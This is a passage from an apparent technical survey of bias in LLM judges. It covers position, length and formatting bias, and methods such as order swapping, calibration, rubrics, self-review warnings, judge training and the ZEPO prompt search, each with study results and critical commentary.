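GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reversed their verdicts equally often, but most of GPT-3.5's reversals cancelled out, while Opus's nearly always moved towards the second response.

The direction of the lean is hard to predict. Eleven of the 15 judges leaned towards the second response on MT-Bench, whereas Zheng and colleagues had found in 2023 that most judges favoured the first. The direction also changes with the task. On DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, GPT-4 leaned towards the first response, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had almost no lean on MT-Bench, leaned clearly towards the second. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on a correction worked out from someone else's test.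 These models all date from 2023 and 2024, but the 69/31 split that Norman and colleagues found in Qwen 3 8B shows that a newer small model can lean just as heavily.

Shi and colleagues also repeated a sample of prompts three times and concluded that the bias of capable judges is not random, which is mostly right. GPT-4's verdicts matched the most common of the three 97% of the time, which implies that two identical calls disagreed about 6% of the time. Noise would then explain about a third of its 18% reversal rate. The researchers had to discard Gemini 1.5 Flash's result on DevBench. It had the highest consistency of any judge there, 0.92, but 96% of its calls had failed to produce a usable verdict.

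Reversals were more common when the two models were close in quality, which makes sense because position, like rewording, most easily sways a judge that is almost evenly divided. However, part of the reported relationship comes from the scoring method. Shi and colleagues measured closeness by how near a model's win rate was to 50%, and they counted every reversal as half a win. If half of a model's pairs reverse, its win rate has to fall between 25% and 75%, however good the model is. Answer length and prompt length had very little to do with position bias.

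### Order swapping

Order swapping means judging each pair in both orders and combining the results. Suppose a judge gives response X a probability of 0.70 when X comes first and 0.40 when X comes second. The verdict reverses, but the judge's preference for X in the first order is stronger than its preference against X in the second. The average is:

$$\bar{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70 + 0.40) = 0.55$$

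X therefore wins narrowly. Each response has occupied each slot once, so neither gains from its position. This method requires a second call for every pair. Evaluators can also combine order swapping with the automatic prompt search described later.

An evaluator who sees only the letters has to use a cruder rule, which declares a winner if the same response wins in both orders and a tie otherwise. This rule turns X's narrow win into a tie. Because the letters don't show how strongly the judge preferred each response, the rule also calls a tie when a response gets 0.95 in one order and 0.45 in the other, an average of 0.70, but awards a win to a response that gets 0.55 both times.

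Ties can be common. Claude 3 Opus, with its reversal rate of 30%, would have declared ties on 30% of the MT-Bench pairs. A leaderboard can count each tie as half a win for both models. A team that needs a winner for every pair, for example to train a reward model, must drop the tied pairs, which are mostly close comparisons, or settle them some other way.

### How much order swapping helps

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested order swapping on four open models from 2024, using pairs of answers for which people had chosen a winner. Averaging the probabilities from both orders raised accuracy in all 12 combinations of judge and main benchmark, by a mean of 1.5 percentage points. The largest gain was from 75.7% to 80.7%, for Qwen2.5 7B on RewardBench, and the smallest was 0.1 points. On JudgeBench, a harder set of reasoning and knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell by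 1.4 points, which may be due to chance.

Gains of this size should be expected. When the two orders produce different winners, one verdict matches the human choice, so a judge shown one order at random is already right on half of those pairs on average. If 20% of pairs reverse and averaging picks the right response on 60% of them, accuracy rises by 20% × (0.60 − 0.50), or 2 percentage points. Order swapping makes a judge fairer to each response, but it can make the judge much more accurate only if reversals are common and the stronger of the two preferences is usually right.

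Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked texts by pairwise comparison. Averaging both orders improved the correlation with human ratings of coherence for all three judges on all three datasets, mostly by 0.03 or less. The exception was Mistral 7B on news summaries, where the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.33. They attribute GPT-3.5's small gains to overconfidence, meaning it put nearly all its probability on one letter. That may be true, but Llama 2 7B's gains were about as small.

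Averaged probabilities are more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. Badshah and colleagues measured how often a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. For Qwen2.5 14B on MT-Bench, the probability from a single call scored 0.70 and the average over both answer orders scored 0.78. Using only whether the two votes agreed scored 0.68. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the votes from two calls did worse than the probability from one call, and in the other they matched it.

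SCOPE uses this confidence to let the judge abstain. The evaluator uses human-labelled comparisons to find the lowest confidence threshold at which the accepted verdicts contain few enough errors. If the limit is 10% and a threshold accepts 200 labelled verdicts, at most 19 of them can be wrong, one fewer than 10% would allow. With this limit, Qwen2.5 7B judged only 25% of MT-Bench pairs, with an error rate of 9.7%, compared with 26.9% when it judged every pair. Llama 3.1 70B judged 54% at about the same error rate.

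The paper overstates its result when it presents the limit as guaranteed however weak the judge is. A judge that guesses is wrong on half of the verdicts it accepts, yet the rule would still let it accept some new ones if its ten most confident labelled verdicts all happened to be right. In the experiments, average error stayed below the limit. The labels must also come from the same kind of comparisons the judge will face later.

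In an appendix experiment with two Qwen judges, taking the majority of five randomly sampled verdicts was 7 to 10 points more accurate than averaging both answer orders. It is unclear where such a large gain would come from, because a majority of samples should tend towards the verdict that the judge already considers more probable.

The prompt in these experiments told the judges to avoid position bias, but the order of the answers still changed some of their verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a later paper with the same short title as Shi and colleagues' study, compares nine ways of reducing bias. The next section covers this comparison.

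### Dividing out the average lean

Calibration, in this context, means estimating how far a judge leans towards each letter and correcting its probabilities accordingly. It can avoid the second call. In the earlier example, slot A received 0.70 when X was first and 0.60 when X was second, so the judge answered A both times. Suppose that the judge gives A an average probability of 0.65 over a large batch of randomly ordered pairs. A score of 0.60 is then low for slot A. Dividing each probability by its average shows this:

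| Option | Probability | Batch average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.14 |

B has the higher ratio, so the verdict changes from A to B, and X wins. In the other order, A's 0.70 is above the average of 0.65, so X wins again. With two options, the division has the same effect as raising the cut-off for an A verdict from 0.5 to 0.65.

This method is batch calibration, which Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, proposed for classification in general. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the average for each option $y$ is:

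$$\bar{p}(y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x_i)$$

Their version subtracts the average on a logarithmic scale instead of dividing by it, which can shift the cut-off slightly. The evaluator can calculate the average once the whole batch is complete or update it as results arrive, but with updating, the earliest verdicts depend on a rough estimate. The method had the highest average accuracy of those they compared on 13 classification tasks, but that does not establish how well it works for pairwise judging.

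Batch calibration applies one correction to every pair. It worked perfectly in the example because the pair's own lean, the average of 0.70 and 0.60, happened to equal the batch average of 0.65. If slot A instead received 0.90 in one order and 0.70 in the other, both would exceed 0.65 and the judge would still change its verdict when the order was swapped. The method also can't help a judge like the erratic one, whose leans in opposite directions cancel in the average and leave no overall lean to correct. Order swapping handles both cases because it compares the two orders for each pair.

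This correction also fails when the judge is overconfident. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.99 on 65 pairs and 0.01 on 35. The batch average is about 0.65, but using it as the cut-off leaves the verdicts at 65/35 because every score is far from it.

The correction assumes that both options should win equally often. Randomly assigning answers to slots A and B makes this true. If the evaluator had always put the stronger model in slot A, calibration would remove a genuine preference. Random assignment can't justify the same assumption for pointwise scores. Liu and colleagues note that people gave 86.7% of the summaries in one dataset the top mark for factual consistency, so a judge that often gives a 5 on that dataset is not necessarily biased. A later section considers when a uniform target is justified.

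### Estimating the lean from empty inputs

Contextual calibration is an older method that needs no batch. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few labelled examples and had it classify short texts as positive or negative. They then replaced the text with "N/A". An unbiased model would have given each label a probability of 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. To correct for this bias, they divided each label's probability on later texts by its average probability across three inputs with no content: "N/A", a blank and a placeholder for a missing word.

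The lean could greatly reduce accuracy. With one prompt for classifying film reviews, GPT-3 labelled far too many as positive, but raising the cut-off for a positive label from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate. Across the tasks tested, contextual calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

For a pairwise judge, the obvious version puts "N/A" in both response slots and measures the probability of answer A. But the judge may treat these placeholders differently from real responses. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" as both the question and the sentence, the two texts matched and the model leaned towards yes, so the correction added a new bias. Replacing "N/A" with random words also failed on this task.

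A test with two identical inputs could also miss position bias completely if the judge is allowed to declare ties. Zheng and colleagues' judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, but showed strong position bias when the answers differed.

### When token probabilities are unavailable

The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Extra calls | Token probabilities | Other requirement |
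|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapping with votes | One per pair | No | A rule for ties |
| Order swapping with probabilities | One per pair | Yes | None |
| Batch calibration | None | Yes | A batch of randomly ordered pairs |
| Contextual calibration | One to three per judge prompt | Yes | A suitable empty input |

Some model providers do not expose token probabilities, so only votes can be used with their models. Partial access can be enough, as Liu and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but A and B were normally among them.

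Probabilities are also less informative when the judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. The explanation usually determines which letter the judge will choose, so each letter's probability is close to 0 or 1. Badshah and colleagues removed the request for an explanation from their prompt so that they could read the probabilities directly. Doing this may reduce accuracy, since explanations improved ChatGPT's ratings in the study described earlier.

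The alternative is to estimate the probabilities by sampling, as G-Eval does, but in both orders. With ten samples per order, X might win 7 times when it comes first and 4 times when it comes second, so its average win rate is again 0.55. This keeps the explanations and works with any model, but it takes 20 calls for each pair.

### A learned correction across several judges

Order swapping and calibration work on one judge at a time. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the disagreements between ten judges to train a correction without human labels. It mainly targets self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers like its own, and addresses position bias only secondarily.

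In their set-up, each judge keeps a rating for every model it evaluates, using the Elo system from chess. After a comparison, model $i$'s rating changes as follows:

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(r - \hat{p})$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\hat{p}$ is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply, and $K$ sets the size of the change. An unexpected win therefore earns more points than an expected one. UDA adds a small neural network that chooses $K$ for each comparison and replaces $r$ with a value between 0 and 1. The network's inputs describe how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same question. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average across all ten judges.

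Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 500 Arena-Hard questions and tested it on 100 new ones with human labels. The spread between the judges' ratings shrank by 63%, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings gave a higher correlation of 0.89, so averaging is the better choice for anyone who can run all ten. The learned correction would be useful to someone who trains it once and later runs a single judge, but the test used the same ten models as training, so it does not show how well the correction transfers to others.

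It is also unclear how much UDA corrects the judges' verdicts. In the published update rule, a value produced by the network replaces the verdict, and the network does not take the verdict as an input. The network may be predicting the consensus from the texts, which would bring the ratings together regardless of what the judges had decided.

Agreement between judges was a poor guide to accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the inputs describing the judge's own answer, the judges agreed slightly more with one another, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, well below its original value. They also acknowledge that if most of the judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, training may reinforce it. The same would apply to a shared lean towards one position, so the evaluator still has to balance the order of the responses before combining the judges.

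## Writing warnings, rubrics and self-review into the prompt

Order swapping works because an evaluator can move a response to the other slot. A response's length, formatting and tone move with it, so a judge that prefers long answers picks the longer one in both orders and passes the swap test. People who write judge prompts usually try to reduce such biases by changing the instructions. Applied to the earlier prompt for comparing summaries, the common additions could look like this:

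| Addition | Example wording | Calls per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | "A longer summary is not necessarily better. Ignore length." | 1 |
| Reasons first | "Compare the summaries point by point, then give the letter on the last line." | 1 |
| Rubric | "Rate each summary from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for coverage, then choose A or B." | 1 |
| Self-review | After the verdict: "You chose A. Did length influence that choice?" Then: "Judge the pair again, using this analysis." | 3 |

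### Measuring a preference for length or formatting

In *Judging the Judges*, the 2026 comparison of nine methods, Sadman Kabir Soumik first measured how biased five judges were under a plain prompt. Soumik built pairs of equally good responses that differ in one feature, so the right verdict is always a tie. The style pairs present the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. For the length pairs, a model expanded answers of about 64 words to about 178 without adding facts. The position pairs contain the same response twice.

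The signed bias score is the difference between two shares of verdicts:

$$b = P(\text{prefers the response with the feature}) - P(\text{prefers the other response})$$

The style score runs from −1 to 1. If a judge picks the markdown version in 40 of 50 pairs, the prose version in 6 and declares 4 ties, its style score is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68. Unlike the share of A verdicts, this score measures preference for a feature, such as markdown, rather than for a slot.

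| Judge | Style (positive = prefers markdown) | Length (positive = prefers longer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Soumik concludes from position scores of at most 0.04 that position bias has become negligible, but identical responses are a weak test of this when the judge can declare a tie. Swapping the order of real MT-Bench answers raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%. The extra ties come from verdicts that reversed when the order changed, so order must still have affected about one verdict in six.

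The paper describes all five judges as preferring shorter answers in one passage, but its results table shows three clearly preferring longer ones. Claude's score of −0.12 amounts to six pairs out of 50 and GPT-4o's to two, so neither had a clear preference. The judges also preferred longer answers when the extra length was useful. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, each judge preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs.

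A preference for markdown is a bias only if the formatting does not make an answer better. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the style pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The two people agreed on only about half of the pairs, so the sample shows little except that they did not share the judges' strong preference. The preference also depended on the topic. Claude's style score was 1.00 for mathematics and zero for creative writing, and headings and lists arguably make a technical answer easier to read. An evaluator who cares only about content can strip the formatting from both responses before judging, which removes the problem without changing the prompt.

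### Results with rubrics and reasoning

Soumik then tested the methods on 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human labels. The rubric had the judge score each response on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The reasons-first prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The combined method put both into one prompt and ran it in both orders, with a tie if the verdicts disagreed. The remaining methods used repeated calls, several judges, a reference answer or a mixture of these. Agreement with the human labels was as follows:

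| Judge | Plain | Order swapping | Rubric | Reasons first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combined method raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash, but did almost nothing for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro.

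The table contains 20 comparisons with the plain prompt. At the usual 5% significance level, about one would look significant by chance even if no method worked. Soumik therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value below 0.05/20 for the strongest result, 0.05/19 for the next, and so on. In a regression covering all the methods, five improvements were significant before the correction and three remained so after it: the combined method for Claude and for Gemini Flash, and reasons first for Claude. Under a simpler test, which counts only the items where one prompt was right and the other wrong, only the two results for the combined method remained significant.

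Some of the improvement probably comes from better use of ties. People called 24% of the comparisons ties, whereas four of the judges called only 3% or 4% ties under the plain prompt. Order swapping adds ties, and it alone accounted for 4.7 of Gemini Flash's 7.5-point gain. Claude, however, already declared ties about as often as people did, and its agreement rose as its ties fell from 24% to 12% with the combined method and to 4% with reasons first.

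Results on LLMBar support this explanation. In each of its adversarial pairs, one response is clearly better and the other is only superficially appealing, so a tie is always wrong. Order swapping lowered agreement for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points, and the combined method lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. Soumik advises against swapping on such data, but most of the drop probably comes from counting reversed verdicts as ties, which averaging the probabilities would avoid.

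Reasons first was the only one of these methods that did not lower agreement for any judge on either benchmark. Only Claude's gains, about 7 points on MT-Bench and 13 on LLMBar, were statistically clear. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to how much a current judge would gain.

A prompt can raise a judge's agreement with people while also making it more biased. The combined method gave Claude the largest gain in agreement of any judge, but it also raised Claude's style score from 0.68 to 0.73. It moved four of the five judges towards preferring longer answers, and GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.28. Giving reasons first lowered the style score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro, but it did not lower any judge's length score. Anyone who adopts a prompt because it improves agreement with people therefore needs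 to measure the judge's biases separately.

### General and specific rubrics

On its own, Soumik's rubric changed agreement on MT-Bench by between −1.0 and +2.2 points and lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 8 points. It used the same five criteria for every question, and "completeness" and "depth" could easily favour a longer answer. The judge also gave its verdict separately from its scores, so it could rate one response higher and still choose the other.

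A rubric that lists what an answer should cover gives judges less room to reward length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges graded answers against such criteria. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score. The paper attributes this to longer answers tending to meet more of the criteria. The judges also gave almost the same average score to a model that wrote about 230 characters per answer (0.875) and one that wrote about 520 (0.868), which suggests that they were not simply rewarding length.

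This evidence is only suggestive. If the model that wrote shorter answers was also the better one, a length bias could have cancelled out its advantage. The comparison also does not show how the same judges would have graded without the rubric.

An LLM judge's scores can also change with the number and order of criteria in a rubric. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey, founding engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that one model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, but 4 when it scored other criteria at the same time. The average clarity score was also about 3.5% lower when clarity came last in the list of criteria. Evaluators who add a rubric should therefore vary the order of the criteria as well as the wording.

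### When reasons help and what they reveal

Other studies give mixed evidence on asking judges for reasons. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen 3 4B with and without its thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Thinking raised the consistency of its verdicts from 83–91% to 91–94% across several bias tests. These ranges exclude the test for length bias, which was the hardest.

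For pointwise scores, reasoning can remove useful information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared prompts with and without reasoning, using the probability-weighted average score described earlier, and the prompts without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 cases. The suggested cause is that an explanation largely settles the verdict before the evaluator can read the probabilities. In pairwise judging, however, the smaller models relied heavily on reasoning. A small judge should therefore probably explain its reasoning before choosing between two responses, but explanations are often best left out when the evaluator reads scores from probabilities.

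A judge's stated reasons are a poor way to check for bias. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached false labels to pairs of responses, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. On creative writing, moving the "2025" label from one response to the other changed how often Claude 3 Haiku picked the first response by 71 percentage points, yet none of its explanations mentioned the date. Two other models mentioned it in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but the label still changed roughly a third of their verdicts.

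The required output listed the choice before the reason, so these explanations probably came after the decision. The experiment therefore leaves open whether reasoning first would reduce bias. It also shows that evaluators cannot rule out bias by reading a judge's explanations, and have to change the suspected cue and see whether the verdict changes.

### Warning the judge or having it review its verdict

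None of the prompts that Soumik compared in detail named a particular bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that do, using three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B) and seven biases, with 500 test items for each bias. In the false authority test, a model added invented citations to the wrong answer and made the right answer sound casual. Other tests gave the wrong answer a more confident tone or more professional formatting. The bandwagon test tried to sway the judge with a statement about what most people prefer.

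The plain prompt included a general instruction to avoid "any potential bias". The warning replaced this with a description of the specific bias and how to resist it. The warning against false authority stated that citations and academic jargon do not make an answer correct, and that a casual answer may still be right. For self-review, the judge first gave a verdict under the plain prompt. It then received its choice with a description of the bias, analysed in writing whether the bias had affected the choice, and judged the pair again.

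The scores below are averages over the three judges. The position score is the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed, and the other scores are accuracy.

| Bias | Plain | Warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Position | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| Bandwagon | 91.3% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
| Positive tone | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% |
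| Confident tone | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

Self-review improved on the plain prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on position, where consistency fell from 0.800 to 0.782. The warning slightly worsened results in seven combinations, including formatting for all three judges. Most of these losses were under one point, which is too small to take seriously because Yin and colleagues report two scores 0.8 points apart, 0.918 and 0.926, for what appears to be the same self-review test of Claude.

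The warning was clearly better than self-review against false authority. It raised Claude's accuracy from 0.788 to 0.906 and Gemma's from 0.510 to 0.748, while self-review raised Claude's only to 0.844. Claude made 106 mistakes on this test under the plain prompt, of which the warning corrected 62 and self-review 28. Yin and colleagues rule out overcorrection as the reason for self-review's smaller gain, because self-review never turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

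In one example, the question is what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The correct answer, worded hesitantly, is that there is no link with the MMR vaccine. The wrong answer cites the 1998 paper as documenting a link. In its review, the judge noted that the paper was fraudulent but attributed its choice of the wrong answer to relevance to the question, not deference to authority. It therefore recorded no bias and kept the verdict. Yin and colleagues argue that the warning works better because it makes the judge discount the citation before reaching a verdict, so the judge doesn't have to identify its own motive afterwards.

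Two details of their review prompt probably made the problem worse. The prompt included the judge's choice but not the reasons for it, so the judge had to infer them. It also told the judge to report bias only on clear evidence and to treat doubtful cases as unbiased. Asking whether the cited claim is true might work better than asking whether the citation caused the choice, though the study did not test this.

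Yin and colleagues also tried a general review that asked Claude about "any systematic bias", and they describe it as nearly as effective as naming the bias. That is true for position and positive tone, but on length, accuracy rose only from 0.940 to 0.948, compared with 0.986 when the prompt named length. On false authority, it rose to 0.808, compared with 0.844 when the prompt named that bias. The study has no control in which the judge reconsiders its verdict without any mention of bias. The plain prompt forbade explanations, so part of the improvement may come from writing out an analysis.

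### Overcorrection

In the authority, confidence and formatting tests, the misleading feature always appears in the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would get a perfect score on the authority test. The results therefore don't show whether a judge ignores citations or now penalises them.

The remedy is to put the feature on the right answer in half of the test pairs. Here are invented results for a judge with and without a warning about citations:

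| Prompt | Accuracy, citation on wrong answer | Accuracy, citation on right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 95% | 82.5% |
| With warning | 90% | 80% | 85% |

A test with only the first kind of pair would show a gain of 20 points. The true gain is 2.5 points, and the judge's bias has reversed, so the judge now does worse when the right answer is the one with a citation.

More verdicts from the same judge cannot reveal how much correction is right. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for a standard statistical model of pairwise judging. Leaving out position, the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ is:

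$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a response's quality, $x$ is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, $c$ is the strength of the judge's preference for length, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Suppose a long response has a total advantage of 1.0 over a short one. It could be better by 1.0 with an unbiased judge, or better by only 0.2 with a judge that adds 0.8 for length. Both explanations fit the verdicts equally well, however many pairs the judge compares. With position bias, the evaluator can separate the bias from quality by showing the same response in both slots.

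A statistical correction for length therefore has to assume something about quality, usually that it is unrelated to length. In Xu and colleagues' tests, corrections based on this assumption began to do harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. Above that threshold, they mostly removed real differences in quality. Someone who writes "ignore length" in a prompt makes a similar assumption, which is reasonable when the extra words are filler but risky when longer answers are often more complete.

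Xu and colleagues describe two options. The evaluator can check whether the correction improves agreement with trusted labels on a small set of at least ten responses, or show the judge the same content at two lengths, as Soumik's length pairs roughly do, so that any preference must come from the presentation. When the task was to find the five best of 30 answers, the correction helped five cheap, biased judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of them, but it did not help the strongest judges.

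### The same instruction can help one judge and harm another

A warning can also make position bias worse. Padolsey found that telling judges to avoid position bias made them choose the second option more often, by over 5 percentage points, when the labels were (A) and (B). In one set-up that had been more balanced, judges given the instruction chose A only 26.6% of the time. The same instruction had different effects with other labels. Padolsey singled out the 26.6% figure as notable and gives no sample size for it, so it doesn't indicate how often warnings backfire this badly.

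Yin and colleagues describe position bias in their warning as favouring the first response, and they ask the judge to reconsider if it notices itself doing so. This could help a judge that favours the first slot but worsen the bias of one that favours the second. With this warning, consistency rose for gpt-oss-120b and Gemma but fell from 0.874 to 0.856 for Claude. Yin and colleagues do not report which slot each judge preferred, so this explanation for the mixed results is a guess. Order swapping does not depend on which slot a judge prefers, because it treats both alike.

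The effect also varies with the task. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested five models with a warning about several biases and with a general instruction to check their reasoning for bias. When the prompt contained a false claim about majority opinion, the warning raised average accuracy from 0.47 to 0.66 on a set of human preferences. On chemistry questions, the warning lowered accuracy from 0.50 to 0.48, while the general instruction raised it to 0.58. Neither instruction had much effect on position bias, with average changes between −0.02 and +0.04.

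Averages hide larger differences between models. On the chemistry questions, the warning lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy by 12 points and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 8. Adding five worked examples of unbiased judging raised Llama's accuracy by 38 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 13. Evaluators therefore have to test a warning, like any other change of wording, on their own judge, labels and task.

### Training the judge

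If no prompt works well enough, an evaluator with access to the model's weights can train it to be less biased. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on pairs in which the worse response carried a misleading feature, and rewarded it for choosing the better one. Before training, adding such a feature to new pairs made 26.9% of the model's originally correct verdicts wrong. Training lowered this share to 10.8%, while the same training without the misleading examples lowered it to 20.7%.

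Training with misleading examples made the judge more robust but somewhat worse at general judging. On four general benchmarks, it scored between 0.7 and 3.7 points lower than the judge trained without them. When the training data had as many misleading examples as ordinary ones, the gap on one benchmark grew to more than 8 points.

Training can overcorrect too. The trained judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the same pairs with misleading features added. If it had only learned to ignore those features, the two figures should be about equal. Since the features nearly always favoured the worse response, the higher score may mean the judge learned to treat them as signs of a bad answer.

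## Searching for a fairer prompt without human labels

Anyone who adds a warning or a rubric to a judge prompt is guessing that it will help, and usually checks by comparing the verdicts with human labels. Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to search for a better prompt without labels, called Zero-shot Evaluation-oriented Prompt Optimization (ZEPO). A program rewords the instruction many times and keeps the wording under which the judge's verdicts split most evenly between A and B.

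### Balanced verdicts matched people better

The idea came from an experiment with Llama-3 8B as the judge. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase an instruction for comparing two texts, then ran the judge under each paraphrase. The judge's agreement with humans varied widely between paraphrases, and so did how often it chose text A. The relationship between the two roughly followed a quadratic curve, with agreement highest when the judge chose A about half the time and falling as its verdicts became more lopsided in either direction.

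A simple model would produce this shape. Suppose a judge splits 200 randomly ordered pairs evenly between A and B, and a new wording makes it more likely to answer A. The closest calls change first. Say 20 verdicts move from B to A, of which 11 had been right. After the move 9 are right, so the judge loses 2 correct verdicts. If the wording favours A more strongly, another 20 verdicts move. These are less close, and the number right falls from 13 to 7. For the 20 after those, it falls from 15 to 5. The total loss is 2, 8 and then 18 correct verdicts as the share of A rises to 60%, 70% and 80%, so the loss is quadratic in the distance from an even split.

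In this model, rewording the prompt only biases the judge towards one letter. Order swapping and calibration already correct this bias, so a prompt search would add little to them. The experiments described below test this by combining the search with swapping.

Zhou and colleagues write that more skewed verdicts "always" reduce a judge's agreement with humans, a strong claim given that the evidence comes from one small judge model.

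### The fairness objective

To compare wordings automatically, the program needs a number for each one. The fairness objective measures how far the preference distribution is from uniform. For an instruction $I$ and $J$ possible verdicts, where $p_j$ is the share of verdicts going to option $j$, it is:

$$\text{fair}(I) = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left|\frac{1}{J} - p_j\right|$$

In pairwise judging without ties, $J$ is 2 and the share of B is $1 - p_A$, so both terms in the sum have the same size:

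$$\text{fair}(I) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\left|\tfrac{1}{2} - p_A\right| + \left|\tfrac{1}{2} - (1 - p_A)\right|\right) = -\left|p_A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The score is therefore the negative of the distance between A's share and one half. It is 0 for an even split and −0.5 for a judge that always gives the same letter. A 70/30 split and a 30/70 split both score −0.2, because the direction of the lean doesn't matter. The formula also works for more than two options, but random ordering justifies expecting equal shares only for A and B, not for a tie option.

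The calculation needs only the letters, so it works with models that do not expose token probabilities.

### How the search works

ZEPO repeats the same few steps:

1. Start with a hand-written instruction, called the seed.
2. Ask an LLM for several paraphrases of it.
3. Run the judge on a set of unlabelled pairs under each paraphrase.
4. Count the A verdicts and compute each paraphrase's fairness score.
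5. Keep the paraphrase with the highest score, and go back to step 2 with it in place of the seed.

Here is one invented round on 200 pairs:

| Instruction | A verdicts | Share of A | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 150 | 75% | −0.25 |
| Paraphrase 1 | 168 | 84% | −0.34 |
| Paraphrase 2 | 131 | 65.5% | −0.155 |
| Paraphrase 3 | 96 | 48% | −0.02 |
| Paraphrase 4 | 62 | 31% | −0.19 |
| Paraphrase 5 | 118 | 59% | −0.09 |

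Paraphrase 3 wins and is paraphrased in the next round. The search is greedy, meaning it keeps only the best wording from each round and discards the others.

The published pseudocode has a small flaw. It picks the best new paraphrase without comparing it with the current instruction, so the search would move to a worse prompt if every paraphrase produced more lopsided judgments. An implementation can avoid this without extra computation by keeping the current instruction among the candidates.

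Zhou and colleagues ran five rounds with five paraphrases each. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the paraphrases at a temperature of 0.9 and was instructed to be "diverse and creative". For each paraphrase, the judge made 2,400 comparisons on SummEval and 840 on News Room (both sets of news summaries with human ratings), and 1,200 on TopicalChat (a set of dialogues).

On SummEval this comes to 25 × 2,400 = 60,000 verdicts for each quality the judge assesses, such as coherence or fluency. That is affordable with a small model on one's own hardware, but not with an expensive commercial one. Order swapping would add the same number of calls over 60,000 pairs, but the search runs only once, while swapping doubles the number of calls for as long as the judge is in use.

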